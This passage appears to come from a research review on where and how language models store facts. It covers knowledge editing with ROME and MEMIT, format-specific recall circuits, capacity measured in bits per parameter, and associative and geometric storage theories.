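Edits also often fail to carry over to the facts they imply. In an example from Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023), an edit changes the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of such implications. The model might link Humphrey to Dublin directly, through a link that the edit leaves in place. Or it might look up the university too late in the forward pass to find the city, as with some of the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied. So we can't tell from a failed implication whether the first fact had a location.

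Repeated edits also damage the model. Each update slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and if C comes from the original text sample, the formula doesn't protect earlier edits. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues made long series of edits with ROME and MEMIT. The models at first gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly. AlphaEdit, an editing method from 2024, tries to prevent this by removing the part of each update that would change the outputs for a sample of existing keys.

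ROME is still used, mostly as a research tool. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses it to edit moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, with a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B. The study uses a software library's default layer instead of running causal tracing, which is reasonable given what Hase and colleagues found. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the edits to identify which layer and which relation someone has edited, which could help expose planted falsehoods. Neither use requires the fact to have been originally stored in the edited layer.

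### The same fact in different question formats

If a model keeps one record of a fact, the format of the question should not matter once the model can handle that format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They asked for each fact in six formats:

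- completing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right option from four
- choosing the wrong option from two
- judging a statement true or false

They followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through 105 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They counted a fact as known in a format once the average probability of the right answer across ten wordings, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6, and a format as learned once the model knew at least 25% of the facts in it.

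Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" at step 100,000 and learns multiple choice at step 150,000. With a shared store, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 150,000 at the latest. In general, with E for the step at which something first appears, the prediction is

E(fact in this format) ≤ max(E(fact in any other format), E(this format))

In the smaller model, the prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it failed for 50.3%. Stricter and looser thresholds gave similar rates in the smaller model but lower rates, 33.5–44.7%, in the larger one.

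The test is strict, though. When a format first counts as learned, the model may still get up to three quarters of the facts wrong in it, and each of these facts that it already got right in another format can count as a violation. Even a shared store could therefore produce many violations if the model improved at the format gradually. Also, when the model first got a fact right in one of the three formats where it chooses or judges an answer, it often didn't get that fact right on time in the formats where it produces an answer. The reverse was less common. As Elhelo and colleagues note, recognising an answer probably takes less knowledge than producing it, so a single weak record might be enough to recognise an answer but not to produce it.

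A second analysis does not depend on timing. Elhelo and colleagues modelled the log-probability of the right answer as one amount for the fact plus one for the format, and measured how much variance this sum left unexplained, beyond the variation between wordings. In the finished 7B model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance. This rules out a shared store in which a change of format makes every fact easier or harder by the same amount. But a shared store could still produce this result. For example, the wrong options came at random from the other answers, so a multiple-choice question could be easy for one fact and hard for another.

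### Masks for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model behind each fact in each format. They used two OLMo 2 models and two Gemma 2 models, dropped sentence completion, and added questions that need two facts where the data allowed. For every pair of fact and format, they trained a mask, which is a list of on-off switches for all the attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Training rewarded masks that selected few parts and met three criteria:

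- **Necessity:** Switching off the selected parts should reduce the right answer's probability to chance.
- **Sufficiency:** The researchers replace the subject with a meaningless placeholder, so that "France" becomes "xx", and patch in the selected parts' activations from the original prompt. The right answer should return.
- **Specificity:** Neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.

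In their main example, the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the selected parts cut target accuracy by 29–89%, depending on the format, and changed everything else by at most 8%. Patching restored 69–102% of the accuracy that the placeholder had removed. All these figures come from wordings that the researchers had not used to train the masks. Results were similar in the other models. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, switching off the selected parts cut target accuracy by 10–93%.

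The masks for one fact had to use different parts for each format, but even without this rule, two masks for the same fact shared only about 5% of their combined neurons. That is still more than the 0.4% expected from random choices in the same layers, so the masks may have a small core in common.

Parts used in formats that require producing an answer were easier to remove cleanly than parts used in formats that require choosing or judging one. On a scale where 0 means that removal destroys the target and affects nothing else, the first group averaged 0.11 and the second 0.21.

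### Reasoning around a removed part

Elhelo and colleagues suspected that chain of thought helps recall partly because it lets a model use what it has encoded for other formats. They repeated the removals while the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, removing a format's own parts cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly and by 12–30% when it reasoned first. For each fact, they also removed the parts of another format, choosing the format whose parts did the most damage when removed. Accuracy then fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% with reasoning.

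Both results fit the idea that reasoning draws on several encodings. However, the masks were trained to damage direct answers in one format and spare them in the others. They were not trained on reasoning, so one would expect them to do both jobs less well there. Damage can also add up over the many tokens of a written chain of reasoning. The recovery is still informative, because it shows that the model could often reach a fact another way when it could no longer give it directly.

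### Separate copies or separate routes

The masks could mean that the model stores "Paris" several times, or that it stores "Paris" once and reaches it by a different route for each format. Elhelo and colleagues argue against the simplest version of the second idea, in which each format has general machinery for reading a shared store. Removing that machinery would damage every fact in that format, and removing the store would damage the fact in every format, but the masks did neither. The selected parts depend on both the fact and the format. Elhelo and colleagues say that it therefore makes no difference whether these parts are called storage or readout, since a readout that serves one fact already encodes which fact that is.

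This last step seems premature, because a part can encode that the question is about France without encoding that the capital is Paris. Some neurons might respond to "France" in open questions and others in true-or-false statements, and both groups might activate the same later neurons, which supply "Paris". The sufficiency test does not rule this out because, as in causal tracing, the restored activations may only identify the subject.

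More importantly, the search could not have selected a store shared across formats, because switching one off would damage recall of the fact in every format, which training penalised. The masks are good evidence that some parts matter for one fact in one format, but they don't show whether other parts serve all formats. Accuracy on the target also often stayed well above zero, so something outside the mask was probably contributing.

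Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how many sets of parts encode a fact, and that a selected set may not encode it fully. They suggest searching again within one format after excluding the parts already found. A second complete set would point to redundant copies unrelated to format. To look for a shared store, one could reverse the specificity criterion and search for parts whose removal damages one fact in all formats but not other facts. If such parts existed and supplied the object themselves, the masks would be better described as routes to the shared store.

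Training may explain why recall depends on the form of the question. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 120,000 invented people. When each person had one biography, Pythia-160m correctly predicted the first token of 96% of the facts in the wording it had seen, but only 15% in new wordings. With five differently worded biographies per person, it scored 95% in new wordings. A 500-million-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern.

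In their theory, worked out for a one-layer model, each token in the prompt adds its own support for possible answers. If a person appears in only one sentence pattern, the words of the pattern also help to predict the answer, and the model comes to rely on them. More varied wording makes these words less informative, so the model relies more on the name. Switching from an open question to multiple choice is a bigger change than rewording a sentence, but the same process could tie a fact to the formats in which the training text presents it. Elhelo and colleagues leave this possibility for later research.

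### How far a model resembles a database

A model is like a database in some respects. It returns facts about particular subjects, and a researcher can change one answer while leaving most answers about similar subjects unchanged. This would be hard to explain if every fact depended equally on every parameter.

The database analogy fails on consistency. In a well-designed database, each fact has one authoritative record, and anything derived from that record changes with it. The software can also report that a record is missing. An edited model may give the new university but the old city, or the new answer to a question but the old answer when the question is reversed. Meng and colleagues add that even after a successful edit, a model generates plausible further facts that have no basis.

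Duplicate records don't explain all of this. Databases often keep copies of a record for speed, and these can become inconsistent, but an administrator can list the copies and update each one. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a fact may not be stored as separate copies that someone could list.

The difference matters most in practice when someone needs to delete information. They can delete a private address and its copies from a database, then check that they are gone. Elhelo and colleagues warn that after a developer removes a fact from a model, testing only with direct questions may miss that the model can still pick it out of a list or recover it through step-by-step reasoning.

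## How many facts fit, and in what form they are stored

Researchers can measure how many facts a model stores without knowing where it stores them. This requires training text with a known amount of information, which ordinary text doesn't provide. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) therefore trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

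Each person has one of 160 million possible names and six attributes: birth date (67,200 possible values), birth city (200), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and gender (2). The attributes are random and independent, so no rule predicts them. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of attributes, and specifying one takes 47.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

The model's loss shows how many of these bits it has learned. With losses in bits, the capacity per parameter is

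R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of attribute combinations and P the number of parameters. If the model knows all of a person's attributes, the attribute loss is zero and it scores the full 47.6 bits. If it knows everything except the birth city and guesses evenly among the 200 cities, it loses log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits and scores 40. Phrases such as "was born in" don't count.

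Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models' capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3 bits. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 2 billion bits. Six facts about a person take 47.6 bits, so the model could store about 250 million facts about 42 million people. Counting the bits in the names as well lowers this to about 40 million people. The number of facts that fit depends on the kind of fact, since a birth date takes 16 bits and a gender takes only one.

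Real training text includes useless material, which can reduce how many facts a model stores. When the models read seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, their capacity for facts they saw 100 times fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of two when each useful passage started with a special marker, much as a web page might start with its site's name. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, but they base this on a word count and a guess about how much knowledge the words contain.

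Removing every feed-forward layer left capacity about the same with 1,000 exposures, but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 with 100 exposures. Attention layers can therefore store facts, although these results don't show how much they store in a model that has both kinds of layer.

A model can store many facts without being able to use them. Models that saw only one fixed biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that facts learned this way are almost impossible to extract with questions, even after further training on question answering. Varying the wording of the biographies again solves the problem.

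### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) got a higher figure by training GPT-style models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorisation by how much a model helped to compress the strings. If the model gives every token in a string a probability of one half, the string takes 64 bits to encode, and the other 640 count as memorised.

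As the researchers added strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each parameter stored nothing.

Memorisation of ordinary text is harder to measure because a model can predict much of the text without memorising it. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model that had learned from far more text. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 70 with the model being tested, the 30-bit difference counts as memorisation. Models memorised their training text until they reached capacity. With still larger datasets, they memorised less and began to generalise.

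The biography method counts only names and attributes, while the string method counts anything that helps reproduce the training data. The 3.6-bit figure therefore doesn't mean a model can store almost twice as many facts as the biography experiments suggest.

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) applied both kinds of measure to small models trained with weights that could take only three values, except in the embedding and output matrices. Late in training, the biography capacity of the larger models collapsed, but the compression measure showed no drop. In all 11 collapsed models examined closely, the whole increase in loss came from the month of birth, which these models had never learned to predict. The output weights for the months had grown so large that the models gave high probability to wrong months. A loss of 29 bits on the month would cancel 29 bits of correct knowledge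 in the formula, even if the model still predicted the person's university and employer correctly. Paudel and Sheshappanavar say it is unsettled how much knowledge the models had lost.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If capacity grows with the number of parameters, one might estimate a model's size from how many facts it stores. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this because companies often keep the size of their models secret. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Li fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of model size for 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and it explained 91% of the variance.

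The estimates are still rough. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, 72% of predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The estimates also understate the size of models that refuse many questions.

The capacity limit has little bearing on Li's estimate, although Li presents the method as an application of it and treats 2 and 3.6 bits as the ends of a range. Li puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits. At that size, the answers to all 1,400 questions would take less than 13,000 bits, which a tiny model could store. The estimate assumes that a model which knows these obscure facts also knows many others like them, and whether it does depends on its training text as well as its size. Li also removed questions that a weaker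 reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the fit look better than it would on unselected questions.

Newer models did not know noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size, although they did better on other benchmarks. Li's explanation is that better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. In models that divide their layers into experts, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number active for each token. This agrees with an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but had only 1.3 times less capacity than ordinary models.

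### Facts as sums of outer products

Capacity figures don't reveal how the parameters encode the facts. In one account, a weight matrix is an associative memory, as in the derivation of ROME. Each fact links a key vector k, for example one that represents France, to a value vector v that represents Paris, and the matrix is a sum of outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ

Multiplying W by k₁ gives

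Wk₁ = (k₁ · k₁)v₁ + (k₂ · k₁)v₂ + … + (k_n · k₁)v_n

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, only v₁ is left. A space with d dimensions has room for only d such keys, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. Two random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±0.03, so each of the other facts adds only a little noise.

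The noise limits how many facts fit. Suppose the keys and values are random and the model chooses the value with the largest dot product with Wk₁. The correct value scores about 1. With a large number n of facts in d dimensions, the scores of wrong values vary around zero by about √n/d. In 1,000 dimensions, this spread is 0.1 for 10,000 facts, so errors are rare. For a million facts it is 1, as large as the correct score. The matrix also has a million entries, so the number of facts it can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

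Alberto Bietti and colleagues applied this older idea to transformers in 2023. Eshaan Nichani and colleagues later proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can store R facts about each of N subjects in its attention or feed-forward parameters. The number of parameters it needs grows as N × R, apart from logarithmic factors.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) built feed-forward layers that store facts with 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than those of Nichani and colleagues. In each layer, an encoder maps each key to a short code, and a linear decoder expands the code into a vector that is closer to the right value than to any other. The size of these layers grew with the number of facts at the same rate as that of layers trained by gradient descent. A simple mechanism could therefore account for how much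 trained layers store, although trained layers may use a different one.

Packing more facts into a layer made it harder for the rest of the transformer to use. In a one-layer transformer with a modified architecture, Dugan and colleagues could replace the whole fact-storing layer with one that contained different facts. The model then gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, replacing the layer scored twice as high as editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT. But they had designed the model to keep its facts in one replaceable layer, and the evidence on recall suggests that ordinary language models don't store facts this way.

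### Facts in the subject's own vector

In an associative memory, the subject's vector is an arbitrary label. But training can also change that vector, so it could already contain the answers. In 2025, Shahriar Noroozizadeh and colleagues reported that in transformers with trainable embeddings, the arrangement of the vectors tends to reflect the relations between the things they represent. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues developed a theory of this geometric storage in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026).

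In their construction, each possible attribute has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, all of them 1 or −1. The subject's vector contains the codes of its R attributes, one after another, plus one entry that is used for the number of the relation. The required width is therefore

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

For 10 relations and a million subjects, log₂ N is 19.93, so d is about 1,197, which is less than GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects would add only 60 dimensions.

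Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's, and a small feed-forward network selects the right code. For each entry v of each code, it computes

ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f)

where f is 0 for the relation in the question and at least 2 for all others. Suppose the Colosseum's vector contains (1, −1) for Rome as its city and (−1, −1) for Italy as its country. If the question asks for the country, f is 2 for the city code, so every ReLU in that part gives 0. For the country code f is 0, and the code passes through unchanged. The network then adds the two parts and gets the code for Italy. It works the same way for any subject, so it doesn't have to store any facts itself.

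This moves the facts from the layers into the embeddings, which saves parameters in the layers but not in the model as a whole. A table of a million subject vectors with 1,197 entries each contains about 1.2 billion numbers, or 120 for each of the 10 million facts. Ravfogel and colleagues say that storing the facts in the layers would take a similar number of parameters in total. For questions that chain two relations, each vector would have to hold 100 answers instead of 10, unless a much wider network looked up the intermediate answer or the model wrote it out.

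To see whether training finds this solution, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. In a control, they fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, so the model had to store the facts elsewhere.

| Test | Trainable vectors | Fixed random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Width needed for 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Reading attributes from the subject's vector with a linear map | almost perfect | chance |
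| Errors that give another attribute of the same subject, at about 57% accuracy | 84% | 39% |
| Accuracy on new facts without retraining | substantial | near chance |

The formula gives 1,153 dimensions for this case, so the trained models were far more efficient than the construction. According to the theory, the selector should confuse the attributes of one subject when a vector is too narrow to keep its codes apart, and this confusion was by far the most common mistake.

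In the most informative test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the feed-forward layer, invented new facts, and calculated subject vectors from which the existing linear maps would read the new attributes. With these vectors, the frozen layer produced correct answers to many questions about the new facts. A layer that linked particular subjects to particular answers would have failed, so most of the facts must have been in the vectors. But accuracy was not perfect, so the layer may have adapted somewhat to the original facts.

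*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) also found that embeddings matter. Its small transformers failed to recall facts in new contexts if each fact had appeared in too few contexts during training. Replacing either the input embeddings or the unembedding with that of a better-trained model did not fix this, but replacing both helped.

### What this says about real language models

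In a real model, a subject such as "Space Needle" spans several tokens, so no single row of the embedding table can contain its attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the geometric structure may form in later layers instead. To test this on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a linear map for each relation to predict the output direction of the answer's first token from the subject's vector.

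At the best layer, the map ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary 58–66% of the time for people it was not trained on, and 33–46% of the time for films, depending on the model. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, the maps were right 53–55% of the time in three models, while always giving the most common answer was right 14–18% of the time. Scores were lower when the maps used the input embeddings, and usually peaked in the second half of the network.

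These results are preliminary because nobody changed the vectors to see whether the models' answers changed too. A linear map can also use indirect clues, such as a name that is common in one country, even if the model hasn't stored the fact itself.

Even if later layers select attributes from the subject's vector, something must first add them to it. The experiments on recall suggest that early feed-forward layers do much of this. Those layers could be associative memories, in which case a model would use both forms of storage. The early layers' parameters would store the attributes permanently, and the subject's vector at a middle layer would hold a temporary copy.

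### An attempt to read a lookup neuron by neuron

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to work out how early layers perform such a lookup by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup to a few early feed-forward layers at the last token of the athlete's name. After these layers, a linear map could extract the sport from the residual stream.

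They could not explain how the neurons in between turned a name into a sport. The lookup was spread over many neurons, each of which contributed for many athletes. They found no simple set of intermediate steps that would make the process easier to follow.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the task itself. In modular addition, one rule covers every pair of numbers, so researchers can discover the rule and check it on new cases. An athlete's name gives almost no clue to their sport, so a model has to store the answers more or less one by one. An associative memory makes the individual facts harder to find, because every entry of the matrix is a sum over all of them. A researcher can understand how such a matrix works in general and still learn nothing about a particular athlete from a single weight. Superposition adds to the problem when names share neurons.

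### A separate table for lookups

In 2026, Xin Cheng and colleagues proposed a language model that fetches stored vectors from a separate memory instead of computing them. Ravfogel and colleagues connect such designs with geometric storage because both store information in tables of vectors.

A separate table is appealing because it is efficient. In the example with a million subjects, finding one subject's vector means reading only 1,197 of 1.2 billion numbers. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input by all its parameters at every token, even if only a few of the facts it stores are relevant. If a table can take over some of this work, ordinary transformers probably use part of their computation to imitate a lookup.

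That would fit the finding that knowledge depends more on how many parameters a model has than on how many it uses at a time. But it doesn't show that ordinary models keep their facts apart from the rest of their computation, since a designer can separate two functions that training would have mixed. A table also needs a definite key. It can store a vector for "Colosseum", but if the text says "the arena in Rome where gladiators fought", the model first has to work out which building the phrase describes.
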